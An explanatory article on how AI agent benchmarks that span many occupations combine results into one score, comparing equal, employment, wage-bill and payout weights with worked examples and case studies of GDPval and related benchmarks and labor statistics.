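# Weighting occupations by wages, employment or contract payouts in AI agent benchmarks

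## How results from many occupations become one score

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, so that anyone can compare systems on the same basis. For decades the tasks were mostly questions with short answers, but AI agents have made a wider range of tasks possible. An agent is a program, now built around a large language model, that works in a loop. It takes a step, such as opening a file, running code or loading a web page, and uses the result to choose the next one, until it has a finished product. Since that product can be a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a floor plan, researchers have begun to test agents on the work people do for a living. Some of these benchmarks cover one occupation, most often programming. Others cover many. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), for instance, has more than a thousand tasks from 55 subfields of non-physical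 work.

A benchmark that covers many occupations produces a separate result for each one, but most readers want a single score. To combine the results, someone has to decide how much bookkeeping counts relative to nursing or law. Taking a plain average is also such a decision, because it treats all the occupations as equally important.

Whatever the decision, the arithmetic has the same form. Call the results r₁, r₂ and so on, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on. Then

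score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The score is a weighted average, which is the sum of each result times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights. Because of the division, only the proportions between the weights matter, so weights in dollars and in millions of dollars give the same score. Each weight belongs to a domain, which can be an occupation, a whole sector or a job category on a freelance website. The results can be any measure of success on a common scale, such as the fraction of tasks an agent completes, or a win rate, the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the AI's work to a human expert's.

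The formula often applies twice, first to combine task results into a result for each occupation, and then to combine the occupation results into one score. If a benchmark instead averages over all its tasks at once, an occupation with more tasks gets more weight, even if no one intended that.

### One agent, four scores

An invented economy has three occupations. Occupation A has 1,000,000 workers who earn an average of $40,000 a year, B has 200,000 who average $150,000, and C has 20,000 who average $200,000. An agent succeeds on 30% of A's tasks, 70% of B's and 90% of C's. On a freelance platform for the same three kinds of work, clients spend 10% of the money on A, 60% on B and 30% on C.

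An occupation's wage bill is its number of workers times their mean annual pay, which comes to $40 billion for A, $30 billion for B and $4 billion for C.

| Weights | Share of A, B and C in the score | Arithmetic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33%, 33%, 33% | (30 + 70 + 90) / 3 | 63% |
| Employment | 82%, 16%, 2% | (1,000,000 × 30 + 200,000 × 70 + 20,000 × 90) / 1,220,000 | 38% |
| Wage bill | 54%, 41%, 5% | (40 × 30 + 30 × 70 + 4 × 90) / 74 | 49% |
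| Payouts | 10%, 60%, 30% | (10 × 30 + 60 × 70 + 30 × 90) / 100 | 72% |

The three scores measure different things, and none is the true one. The equal-weight figure of 63% is the agent's average score across the listed occupations, regardless of how many people work in each. For questions about workers, the relevant figure is 38%, the chance that the agent can do a task picked at random from a random worker's job. The 49% figure weights occupations by total wages. It is the share of pay that goes to work the agent can do, provided that the benchmark's tasks fairly represent the hours employers pay for, which is a large assumption.

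The 72% describes a different market. It is the share of clients' spending on the platform that goes to jobs the agent could complete. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, counts dollars this way, as does one of the measures that *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies to 230 freelance projects from many trades.

Payouts also weight the jobs within each occupation, because each job has its own price. The table is based on an agent that does equally well on cheap and expensive jobs of the same type. Suppose instead that B consists of seven jobs at $50 and three at $500, and that the agent completes only the cheap ones. It still succeeds on 70% of the jobs in B, but it earns $350 out of $1,850, or 19% of the total payout.

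Why do the four scores lie so far apart? The gap between any weighted score and the equal-weight score has an exact form:

weighted score − equal-weight score = covariance of weights and results / average weight

The covariance is positive when the agent does better in occupations with larger weights and negative when it does worse in them. In the example, the agent does worst where most people work, so weighting by employment lowers the score by 26 points. If it had done equally well in all three occupations, the covariance would be zero and every choice of weights would give the same score. The choice of weights therefore matters only to the extent that agents' performance varies across occupations and that this variation correlates with pay or headcount.

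The choice of weights can also change how agents rank. A second agent that succeeded on half the tasks in every occupation would score 50% under any weights. It would beat the first agent easily under employment weights and by half a point under wage-bill weights, but lose by a wide margin under equal or payout weights. A company choosing which agent to advertise, or a government deciding which to worry about, would get opposite answers from the same test results depending on the weights.

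### Choosing the tasks and scoring them

So far we have taken the three occupations as given, but a benchmark's designers have to choose which occupations to include, and they often do so using the same statistics that they might use for scoring. A selection weight is a statistic's influence on which occupations or tasks enter the benchmark, while a scoring weight is the influence of each included occupation or task on the final score.

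A benchmark can use wages to select occupations without using them to weight the score. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) picked 44 mostly digital occupations by their total wages, but its headline figure is a plain win rate, so it should not be called "wage-weighted". Selection can also depend on more than money, as in *JobBench* (2026), which draws its 130 tasks from 35 occupations that combine economic exposure with a strong wish among workers to hand tasks over to AI.

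The choice of occupations can affect the score more than the choice of weights, because an excluded occupation has a weight of zero. Suppose the invented benchmark leaves out A, perhaps because much of its work is physical. The equal-weight score rises from 63% to 80% and the employment-weighted score from 38% to 72%, although the agent has not improved. The 72% is still a correct employment-weighted average, but it now covers occupations with 220,000 workers instead of 1,220,000, and a reader who sees only the label "employment-weighted" will not know that.

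Agent benchmarks cover occupations unevenly. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match examples from 43 agent benchmarks to occupations, and checked a sample of the matches by hand. The examples cluster in computer and mathematical work, which makes up 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% of the examples involve management, although official figures for May 2025 show that managers hold about 7% of US jobs and earn about 15% of all wages. A plain average of the pooled examples would therefore give management about a fifth of the weight it would get by employment and about a tenth of the weight it would get by wages.

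The opposite error is to apply the weights twice. If designers draw tasks in proportion to the wage bill, so that 40 of every 74 tasks come from A, 30 from B and 4 from C, a plain average over tasks already gives the wage-bill score of 49%. Weighting each task again by its occupation's wage bill squares the weights and lowers the score to 45%, a figure with no obvious meaning.

Survey statisticians have long used weights to correct for uneven sampling. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics deliberately samples large employers more often than small ones. According to its *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics May 2025 Survey Methods*, each sampled business then gets a weight that reflects the inverse of its probability of selection, which cancels out the oversampling. Benchmark designers could do the same if they drew occupations at random with known probabilities. If they take only the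 top few by wages, the other occupations have no chance of selection, and reweighting can't make up for their absence.

### Where the weights come from

The same survey, the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), supplies most of the numbers behind employment and wage-bill weights in the United States. Twice a year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks between 186,000 and 189,000 establishments (generally single workplaces, such as a shop or a factory) how many people they employ in each occupation and what they pay them. It combines six of these rounds, or panels, into a sample of about 1.1 million establishments. The May 2025 estimates therefore include answers from as far back as November 2022, with the older wages adjusted to May 2025. About two thirds of the establishments responded, according to the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*, and the Bureau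 models the rest of the economy from similar businesses that did respond.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) covers some 830 occupations. It reports 155.5 million jobs in May 2025 at a mean annual wage of $69,770, for a national wage bill of about $10.8 trillion. Fast food and counter workers hold 3.9 million of those jobs at an average of $32,150, and lawyers hold 754,500 at $185,840. Weighting by employment therefore gives the counter workers about five times the weight of the lawyers, while weighting by wage bill gives them slightly less weight, since they earn about $125 billion in total and the lawyers earn about $140 billion.

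Even that comparison overstates the counter workers' wage bill, because OEWS counts a part-time job the same as a full-time one. The Bureau converts hourly to annual pay by assuming a working year of 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week for 52 weeks. Somebody who works 20 hours a week at $15 an hour earns $15,600 a year but is counted as earning $31,200. The wage bill is therefore too high wherever part-time work is common. For actors and a few other occupations with irregular hours, the Bureau does not publish an annual wage. Patwardhan and colleagues filled such gaps using the 2,080-hour year and acknowledged that the estimate is imperfect. Applied to the May 2025 figures, that method would assign each of 55,000 actors an annual wage of about $121,000.

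The choice of pay measure also matters more than it appears to. Pay in OEWS includes tips and commissions but leaves out overtime, severance pay and the cost of benefits. The average has to be a mean, because only mean pay multiplied by employment gives total pay. Wang and colleagues nevertheless collected median salaries for their estimates of economic value. For lawyers, whose highest earners pull the mean well above the median, using the median would reduce the calculated wage bill by about 14%.

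OEWS has no data on the tasks people do at work, so benchmark designers get them from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks and activities in each occupation. Both sources use the Standard Occupational Classification, a government list that gives every occupation a code. It classifies people by the work they do, regardless of their training, so an engineer who works as a drafter counts as a drafter. Researchers can use the shared codes to match an occupation's tasks with its headcount and wage.

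O\*NET sometimes divides occupations more finely than the wage data does. Buyers and purchasing agents, for example, are one occupation in the wage data that Patwardhan and colleagues used and three in O\*NET. Such a split doesn't change an occupation's total weight when weights are based on employment or the wage bill, but equal weighting counts each part as a full occupation. If a new edition of the classification divided occupation A into three, and the agent still succeeded on 30% of the tasks in each part, the equal-weight score would drop from 63% to 50%.

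O\*NET can also supply weights for the tasks within an occupation. Its *Task Ratings* file covers 911 occupations and rates tasks on importance, relevance and frequency. Patwardhan and colleagues divided each rating by the maximum on its scale and averaged the three results to get a score for each task. They then divided that score by the sum of the scores for all tasks in the occupation to get the task's weight. For example, a task with an importance of 4 out of 5, a relevance of 80 out of 100 and a frequency of 3.5 out of 7 scores (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.7. If the scores for all tasks in the occupation add up to 14, this task's weight is 5%. They used these weights to decide whether an occupation was digital enough to include, with a threshold of 60% of its weighted tasks.

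None of the three scales records how many hours a task takes or what it is worth to an employer, so a daily five-minute task can get the same weight as a daily five-hour one. The ratings are also judgments by people in the job and occupational experts, and they go out of date. O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) lists new task ratings for 205 occupations in the August 2026 release, which leaves about 700 with older ones. Response rates to the underlying surveys have been falling, and O\*NET has enlarged its samples and used experts more to compensate.

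### The missing self-employed

The most serious omission for comparing wages with payouts is in OEWS, a survey of employers that leaves out the self-employed, along with private household workers, most of agriculture and the military. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put total employment, including the self-employed, at 170.0 million in 2024, compared with 155.5 million jobs in OEWS a year later.

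OEWS leaves out self-employed workers, who make up most of the workforce in some occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors* lists 140,300 jobs in 2025, 65% of them held by self-employed people, while OEWS counts 47,940. The problem also affects occupations that benchmarks have selected for their wages. Real estate agents and brokers are on GDPval's list, but most are self-employed, according to the Bureau's *Real Estate Brokers and Sales Agents*, so their wage bill in OEWS covers only a minority of the people who do the work.

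A benchmark that weights by employment could include self-employed workers by using the National Employment Matrix instead of OEWS. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections Data Overview* explains that the Matrix combines the OEWS occupations with self-employed workers from the Current Population Survey, a survey of households. The Matrix is not enough for weighting by wage bill, because it adds these workers without their earnings.

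OEWS leaves out most freelancers who sell their work through online platforms. If they also have a regular job, OEWS counts that job and its wage, but not their freelance income. Payouts and wage bills therefore come mostly from different people, even where the work looks the same, and no shared code links the two. Mazeika and colleagues sorted their projects by the categories of the freelance platform Upwork after finding that O\*NET's suited such work less well. Comparing a payout-weighted score with a wage-weighted one requires matching the two lists of categories by hand, and there is no official figure for what the self-employed workers in the comparison earn.

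## The case for weighting occupations by total wages

Employers spend far more on some occupations than on others, and the same percentage saving is worth more where the wage bill is larger. In the invented economy above, a 1% saving on occupation B's $30 billion wage bill frees $300 million, while a 1% saving on C's $4 billion frees $40 million. If a score is meant to track what AI could add to the economy, B should count seven and a half times as much as C, even though C's workers earn more per hour.

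### From cost shares to productivity

The economist Charles Hulten gave this argument its general form in 1978. According to Hulten's theorem, a small improvement in one part of an efficient economy raises total productivity by the size of the improvement times that part's weight. Hulten weighted each industry by its sales divided by GDP. The corresponding weight for a task is its share of costs.

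Suppose a business makes its product from n tasks. Each unit of the product takes x₁ units of task 1 at a price of p₁, x₂ units of task 2 at p₂, and so on. The cost of one unit is

c = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Now AI lowers the price of task 1 by a small fraction d. If the business carries on exactly as before, its cost per unit falls by d × p₁x₁. It could save a little more by relying more on the cheaper task and less on the others. But it had already chosen the cheapest mix, and close to the cheapest mix a small adjustment hardly changes the total. The extra saving is proportional to d², which is only 0.01% when d is 1%, so we can ignore it. Dividing by c gives

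proportional fall in cost = (p₁x₁ / c) × d

The fraction in brackets is the task's share of costs. When several tasks each have small savings, the total saving is the sum of those savings, each multiplied by its task's cost share. Lower costs free labor and capital to produce something else, which is the productivity gain. Because wages are only part of costs, every occupation's share of costs is smaller than its share of wages by the same factor, so the proportions between occupations stay the same.

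In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu used the theorem to estimate AI's effect on US productivity over ten years. He took existing ratings of which tasks language models could help with, weighted the occupations by their wage bills, and found that 19.9% of work was exposed. Research on computer vision suggested that automation would be profitable within the decade for 23% of exposed tasks, or 4.6% of all work. Two experiments with AI assistants suggested an average saving of 27% in labor costs, which is about 14.4% of total costs because labor makes up a little over half of them. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives an estimated productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years.

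The inputs describe AI systems from 2023 and earlier, so the result does not show what current systems can do. It is also proportional to each input: if automation were profitable for every exposed task instead of 23% of them, the result would be 2.9%. The weights matter because, if Acemoglu had weighted occupations by headcount, the exposed share would have been a share of workers instead of spending, and multiplying it by a cost saving would not have given a gain in productivity.

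A benchmark measures success, though, and the theorem is about savings. Patwardhan and colleagues show how to get from one to the other. On GDPval's 220 public tasks, an expert's time costs $361 per task on average, and checking a model's attempt costs $86. Suppose an expert lets the model try once, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected cost is

model's cost + $86 + (1 − win rate) × $361

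Running the model costs very little, and $86 is 24% of $361, so the saving is roughly the win rate minus 24 percentage points. The paper defines the win rate as the share of deliverables that graders rated better than the human's, so ties don't count as wins. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a win rate of 39.0% and cuts costs by about 15%. The older GPT-4o, at 12.5%, raises them by 11%, because the expert spends more time checking bad work than the good work saves.

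Hulten's theorem justifies weighting savings by wages, so it supports wage-weighted win rates only to the extent that win rates approximate savings. Wage-weighted win rates and wage-weighted savings would rank models in the same order if checking took the same fraction of the time needed to do the work in every occupation. But a reviewer can check some kinds of work at a glance and has to redo others almost from scratch.

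### How wages decided which occupations entered GDPval

OpenAI followed part of this reasoning when it built GDPval. Its *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) explains that its researchers looked for the main occupations in the industries that contribute most to gross domestic product.

GDPval draws its occupations from the nine sectors that each made up more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Real estate was the largest at 13.8% and information the smallest at 5.4%, and together the nine account for about three quarters of GDP. Construction and hospitality fell below the threshold, so occupations assigned to them were excluded regardless of their total wages.

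Many occupations exist in every sector, so the researchers assigned each one, along with its entire national wage bill, to the sector that employs the most people in it, according to the National Employment Matrix. General and operations managers went to retail with $477 billion, the largest wage bill on the list, and supervisors of office staff went to health care. The assignment determines which other occupations an occupation is ranked against, but doesn't change its wage bill.

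The wage bills came from the May 2024 OEWS data, which cover 831 occupations. The researchers dropped catch-all categories such as "Designers, All Other", which left 761. They then asked GPT-4o to classify each occupation's O\*NET tasks as digital or not, and kept the occupations where digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, using the weights described earlier. They also compared the digital shares with an established economic measure of what jobs involve. As expected, jobs with higher digital shares scored higher on analytical and interpersonal work and lower on manual work. The filter still let through some occupations that involve a lot of physical work, such as registered nurses.

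In each sector, the researchers took the five remaining occupations with the largest wage bills. Retail supplied only four, so GDPval has 44 occupations instead of 45. People in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, a little over a quarter of the national wage bill.

OpenAI chose the top five occupations by total wages within each sector, rather than the top 44 overall. Concierges made the list with total wages of $1.8 billion because few digital occupations belong to real estate. In professional services, fifth place went to project management specialists with $109 billion, so a digital occupation in that sector could have had total wages of $100 billion and still missed the list. A single national ranking would almost certainly have excluded concierges, order clerks and private detectives. OpenAI's procedure covers less of total wages than a national ranking would, but a greater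 variety of work.

### What a task is worth

The dollar value of each GDPval task is the estimated time to complete it multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage. For example, a ten-hour task in an occupation with a median wage of $40 an hour is worth $400. The average for the public set is also about $400, and individual values range from $13 to more than $4,000.

The time and wage figures are both rough. The experts who wrote the tasks reported how long the work takes, and other experts in the occupation checked their figures. The wage is that of a typical worker, but GDPval's experts averaged 14 years of experience, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the wage probably understates what their time would cost. A typical worker might take longer on the same task, though, which would offset some of the error.

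Even a perfect estimate would be a replacement cost, the amount an employer would pay someone to do the task. The result may be worth much more. A lawyer who spends two hours finding a dangerous clause in a contract can save a client millions, but the task would still be counted as two hours of a lawyer's time. Replacement cost is the right measure of labor savings, since AI that finds the same clause saves the client two hours of fees.

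### Equal numbers of tasks, unequal wage bills

Once an occupation is in GDPval, its wages no longer affect its weight in the score. Every occupation supplies five tasks to the public set and 30 to the full set of 1,320. For the main results, each model attempted each public task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The headline score is a plain average of these grades, so each occupation has 1/44 of the weight.

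General and operations managers earn 265 times as much in total as concierges, but each occupation supplies five tasks. If occupations were weighted by total wages, managers would make up about 16% of the score, registered nurses 11% and software developers 8%. Together, these three would make up more than a third of the score, compared with 7% now.

OpenAI has good reason to avoid such weights with so few tasks. If five tasks carry 16% of the score, each counts for more than 3%, and one unusual task could change the order of the models. The tasks also represent only part of each job. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude work that depends on communication between people, a lot of unwritten knowledge or proprietary software, and the public set covers 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks in its occupations. General managers spend much of their time talking to people. If their occupation were weighted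 by its wage bill, five office documents would represent $477 billion in pay, most of which may go to other kinds of work.

A better weight would be the part of total wages paid for work like the benchmark's tasks, but calculating it requires data on how workers divide their hours, which O\*NET does not record.

### The published scores

When OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was the best of the seven models tested. Experts rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the human expert's. In December, Fortune (2025) reported 70.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All these figures include ties.

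OpenAI's launch pages for its later models give no comparable percentage. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, instead gives Elo ratings on GDPval-AA v2, a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760. Elo ratings rank models by how they fare against one another and do not show how often a model matches a human expert. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page from September 2026, includes no GDPval results.

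GDPval's public leaderboard reports at least a win rate and a rate that includes ties, according to Epoch AI. The GDPval paper also breaks the results down by sector and occupation. None of these scores uses wages. OpenAI could use the occupation breakdown to calculate a wage-weighted score, but it has not published one in the paper, the announcement or the launch pages.

The closest published figure comes from *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), which has a different purpose. It measures how much economic value AI models produce for the energy they use on GDPval's 220 public tasks. A model earns a task's full dollar value if it matches or beats the human expert, and nothing otherwise. That value is calculated as in GDPval, from hours and median wages. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judges the work, and human experts agreed with its verdict on 23 of the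 32 tasks checked.

Of the five models compared, GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai produced the most value, averaging $74.19 per task. Each task cost $1.92 and used 0.43 megajoules. Google's Gemma 4 31B produced 44% less value but used 77% less energy, so it produced about 2.4 times as much value per joule. Using mean instead of median wages raises GLM 5.2's average to $85.57.

To combine the occupations, Zeinali and colleagues gave each sector its share of GDP and divided that share among the sector's occupations by employment. They decided against wage-bill weights because each task's dollar value already includes the wage. They were right, since multiplying that value by the wage bill would count pay twice. A dollar amount per task should be weighted by how often people do such tasks, and headcount is a reasonable stand-in for that. Wage-bill weights are suited to percentages, such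 as the share of tasks a model can do.

The sector weights are harder to defend as a measure of labor savings. Real estate has a large share of GDP mainly because of rents, including the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. AI can't save much labor in a sector where most of the value doesn't come from labor. The table compares these weights with the other two options, using the pay figures in the GDPval paper. The wage column leaves out film and video editors, who belong to the information sector, because the paper doesn't give their pay.

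| Sector | Share of GDPval's tasks | Share of the wage bill | Weight by sector GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 11% | 2% | 18% |
| Government | 11% | 4% | 15% |
| Manufacturing | 11% | 7% | 13% |
| Professional services | 11% | 25% | 11% |
| Health care | 11% | 20% | 10% |
| Finance | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Retail | 9% | 20% | 8% |
| Wholesale | 11% | 9% | 8% |
| Information | 11% | 1% | 7% |

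Most of retail's 20% belongs to the general managers, few of whom would think of themselves as retail workers.

Zeinali and colleagues also commissioned GDPWorks, a set of 83 new tasks that adds 36 occupations GDPval lacks. They state that these tasks are not a GDP-weighted sample, and they did not use them for their results.

GLM 5.2's published success rates in each of the 44 GDPval occupations are enough to calculate the missing wage-weighted score for that one model. With ties counted as successes, GLM 5.2 scores 58% whether occupations are weighted equally, by wage bill or by GDP.

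Such close agreement is partly luck. GLM 5.2 succeeded on four of the five tasks for general managers but only one of the five for registered nurses. These two occupations have the largest wage bills, and the good result in one roughly cancels the bad result in the other. If the model had failed one more of the managers' tasks, its wage-weighted score would have dropped by about three points and its equal-weight score by less than half a point. Five tasks per occupation are too few to tell whether GLM 5.2 does equally well in high-wage-bill and low-wage-bill work.

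The comparison with unaided experts may also exaggerate how much employers would save, because many professionals already use AI. Zeinali and colleagues had other experts do the same tasks with AI assistance. These experts took about 23% less time, and GLM 5.2 matched or beat their work about half as often as it did the unaided experts' work. Measured against them, the value GLM 5.2 produced per joule, net of its running costs, was 70% lower.

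### Do wages measure value?

Hulten's theorem assumes that prices reflect value, which for labor means that an hour's wage equals what the hour adds to production. Where employers have a lot of bargaining power, the wage can be lower. If a town's only hospital pays its nurses $40 for an hour that adds $50, a weight based on wages understates the value of their work by a fifth. Where workers have the power, for example because a license limits competition, part of the wage is a transfer from customers, so a weight based on the full wage is too high.

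Some work also benefits or harms people outside the transaction. GDPval lists total pay of $52 billion for securities and financial services sales agents and $24 billion for child, family and school social workers, so weighting by total wages would make the sales agents count more than twice as much. Yet some of a sales agent's pay comes from winning clients who would otherwise have gone to a rival, which adds little to the economy as a whole. A social worker can change the course of a child's life without the child paying anything.

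Weighting by total wages gives unpaid work no weight. If AI took over half the paperwork involved in caring for an elderly parent, millions of people would have more free time, but the wage-weighted score would stay the same. If a family hired someone to do that paperwork, it would count.

Defenders of wage weights can answer some of these objections. Only the proportions between weights affect the score, so a gap between wages and value doesn't matter if it is proportionally the same for every occupation. If every worker earned 20% less than they produced, the score would not change. The alternatives also put a value on work. Weighting by headcount treats a year of anyone's labor as equally valuable. No official data series measures what a social worker's visit is worth, whereas wages at least come from millions of actual transactions.

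Wages are the right measure for some questions. An employer who needs fewer hours of work saves the wages for those hours, whatever the work was worth to society. This is a good reason to use total wages to measure spending on labor, but not to treat the score as a measure of how much better off people would be.

### Large savings and bottlenecks

The derivation above holds for small changes, but AI may bring large ones. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, 2019) shows that the effect of a large change depends on how easily producers can substitute one input for another and how freely workers and other resources can move. When inputs are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other, further improvements bring smaller and smaller gains, and further disruptions do more and more damage. In their calibration,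 accounting for this roughly tripled the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks.

Suppose a law firm spends 40% of its budget on drafting contracts and 60% on reviewing them, and every contract needs both in fixed proportions. If AI makes drafting ten times as productive, drafting costs for the same output fall from 40 to 4 and total costs from 100 to 64, so the firm becomes 1.56 times as productive. Keeping drafting's weight at 40% throughout, so that each 1% improvement in drafting adds 0.4% to the firm's productivity, would overstate the gain as a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5. After the first improvement, drafting is only 6% of costs, so another tenfold improvement would raise the firm's productivity by just 6%.

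The weights in a wage-weighted score can go out of date in the same way. As AI makes some work cheap, spending shifts to work that AI can't yet do. A score that keeps the old weights then overstates the value of further progress on the cheap work. New OEWS data would correct this only after a delay.

The old weights give the wrong answer in the example because they are compounded over a large change in productivity. If they are instead used to calculate the saving as a share of the original costs, they give 40% × 90% = 36%, which is exactly right. If the firm could also replace some review with extra drafting, it would save even more. So as long as wages stay the same, the original cost shares give a lower limit on the saving, even when the change in productivity is large.

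However, wages may change, and the people who drafted the contracts may not be able to review them. If the firm can't find more reviewers, it completes no more contracts than before. It needs fewer drafters, but the economy gains only when those drafters find other useful work. The size of that gain depends on how many people have to move and what else they can do. The wage bill doesn't show either of these. For example, 20,000 surgeons could have the same $4 billion wage bill as 125,000 fast food workers.

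## The case for weighting occupations by number of workers

If 20,000 surgeons and 125,000 fast food workers have the same wage bill, weighting by wages gives the two groups equal weight, even though there are about six times as many fast food workers. Weighting by employment instead counts every worker equally, regardless of pay.

The argument for weighting occupations by number of workers is that a benchmark of people's work should give each worker equal weight. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, general and operations managers earned an average of $134,940 in May 2025. Home health and personal care aides are the largest occupation in the country, with 4.3 million jobs, and their average pay is between $32,150 and $46,590. Under wage-bill weights, one manager counts as much as three or four aides. That makes sense for an employer estimating possible savings, but an aide who loses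 a job loses a livelihood just as the manager does, and may have less to fall back on.

Employment weights suit questions about how many people's work AI could change. A government planning retraining, for example, needs to know how many places to provide, and each worker needs one place regardless of their wage.

Employment weights can't show how much output would change. Suppose an agent saves 100,000 people a tenth of their working time. If they earn $40,000 each, the saved time is worth $400 million a year, and if they earn $200,000 each, it is worth $2 billion. An employment-weighted score would change by the same amount in both cases.

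Even as a measure of people, the score is ambiguous. An agent that scores 38% might be able to do all the work of 38% of workers and none of anyone else's, or 38% of the work of every worker. The first might put many people out of a job, while the second might leave everyone employed but doing different things.

The number of workers whose tasks are mostly within AI's reach depends on how "within reach" is defined. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) matched 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot to the work activities in O\*NET. Almost none of the US workforce had half its tasks represented in the conversations if an activity had to make up 1% of the chatbot's use to count, but almost all of it did if the threshold was 0.01%. They therefore prefer to compare occupations with one another.

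An occupation's headcount is also a poor guide to how many of its workers already use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of US workers and found that people use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half the workers use it.

### Which occupations gain weight

The table uses May 2025 OEWS figures to compare one low-paid occupation with three large occupation groups whose share of wages is well above their share of jobs.

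| Occupation or group | Mean annual pay | Share of jobs | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | $145,260 | 7.2% | 14.9% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | $108,700 | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| Computer and mathematical | $120,080 | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Fast food and counter workers | $32,150 | 2.5% | 1.2% |

An occupation's share of wages divided by its share of jobs equals its mean pay divided by the national mean of $69,770. Managers earn 2.1 times the national mean, so weighting by number of workers instead of total wages cuts their weight by slightly more than half. Fast food workers earn a little under half the mean, so their weight more than doubles.

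Ten of the 22 major groups in OEWS cover managerial, professional and technical work, from business and law to teaching, the arts and health care. Together they have 36% of the jobs and 54% of the wages. Across the whole economy, weighting by employment instead of wages therefore moves 18 percentage points of the total weight from these groups to the others, such as food service, personal care, sales, office support, construction and transport.

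How much this changes a score depends on whether AI does better in well-paid occupations. The covariance formula from earlier also gives the gap between these two kinds of score:

wage-bill score − employment score = r × spread of results × (spread of pay / mean pay)

Here r is the correlation between pay and results across occupations, and each spread is a standard deviation. Both are calculated with every worker counting equally. Tomlinson and colleagues gave each occupation an "applicability" score, based on how often people used Copilot for its activities and how well the chatbot handled them. This score's employment-weighted correlation with pay was only 0.13. If agents' results had the same correlation with pay, and the spreads were 20 points for results and 60% of the mean for pay, the gap would be 0.13 × 20 × 0.6, or about 1.6 points. Chatbot use in 2024 is a poor guide to what agents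 can do now, so the real correlation could be quite different.

Without employment weights, the correlation with pay rises to 0.17 for the goals that users pursued and 0.32 for the actions the chatbot performed. Tomlinson and colleagues explain that large sales and office occupations, which have low pay but high applicability, lose influence when every occupation counts equally. They also point out that equal weighting depends heavily on how the official classification divides jobs. For example, short-order, restaurant, cafeteria and fast food cooks each have their own occupation, while maids and housekeeping cleaners share one.

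### How well agent benchmarks match the workforce

Wang and colleagues compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with all 1,016 occupations in O\*NET. To save computing, they analyzed a sample of 10,288 tasks, drawing from each large benchmark in batches of five until further batches added almost no new kinds of work. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to match each task's instructions with all relevant entries in a list of job families, occupations and skills. Human annotators agreed with about 90% of the matches they checked. Many of the disagreements came from vague instructions. For example, a task to build a music recommendation system could belong to media or to programming.

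For each job family, Wang and colleagues added up two quantities over its occupations:

employment = sum of employment(o)

capital = sum of salary(o) × employment(o)

"Capital" here has nothing to do with machinery or investment. It is roughly the wage bill, with the median salary in place of the mean. For skills, such as getting information or working with computers, they multiplied each occupation's contribution by O\*NET's rating of how important the skill is to that occupation:

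effective employment = sum of employment(o) × importance(o, s)

effective capital = sum of salary(o) × employment(o) × importance(o, s)

In the invented economy, a skill with an importance of 0.5 in occupation A and 0.8 in B and C would have an effective employment of 500,000 + 160,000 + 16,000 = 676,000. This figure measures how much the skill matters across the workforce. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is not the number of people who use the skill.

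The paper's figure for the share of US employment in computer and mathematical work, where the benchmark tasks cluster, is 7.6%. This is more than twice the official May 2025 figure of 3.4%, possibly because it is a share of digital employment only. If nearly all computer work is digital and about 45% of all work is, 3.4% of all jobs would make up about 7.6% of digital work. If 3.4% is the right comparison, benchmarks overrepresent programming even more than the paper suggests.

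Other mostly digital work gets little attention. Wang and colleagues estimate that management is 88% digital, architecture and engineering 71%, and legal work 70%, but these fields receive 1.4%, 0.7% and 0.3% of the benchmark examples, respectively. All three would get more weight under official figures for either jobs or wages. Architecture and engineering have 1.7% of jobs and 2.6% of wages, and legal occupations have 0.8% of jobs and 1.7% of wages.

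Wang and colleagues recommend more benchmarks for management and legal work, partly because these fields have a disproportionate share of pay. Headcount also supports more benchmarks for management, but it gives little reason to prioritize law, since fewer than one in a hundred jobs are in legal occupations. Wang and colleagues attribute the current focus on programming mainly to convenience, because programming tasks are easy to specify and check. They also acknowledge an argument for this focus, that better software engineering could speed up many other kinds of work.

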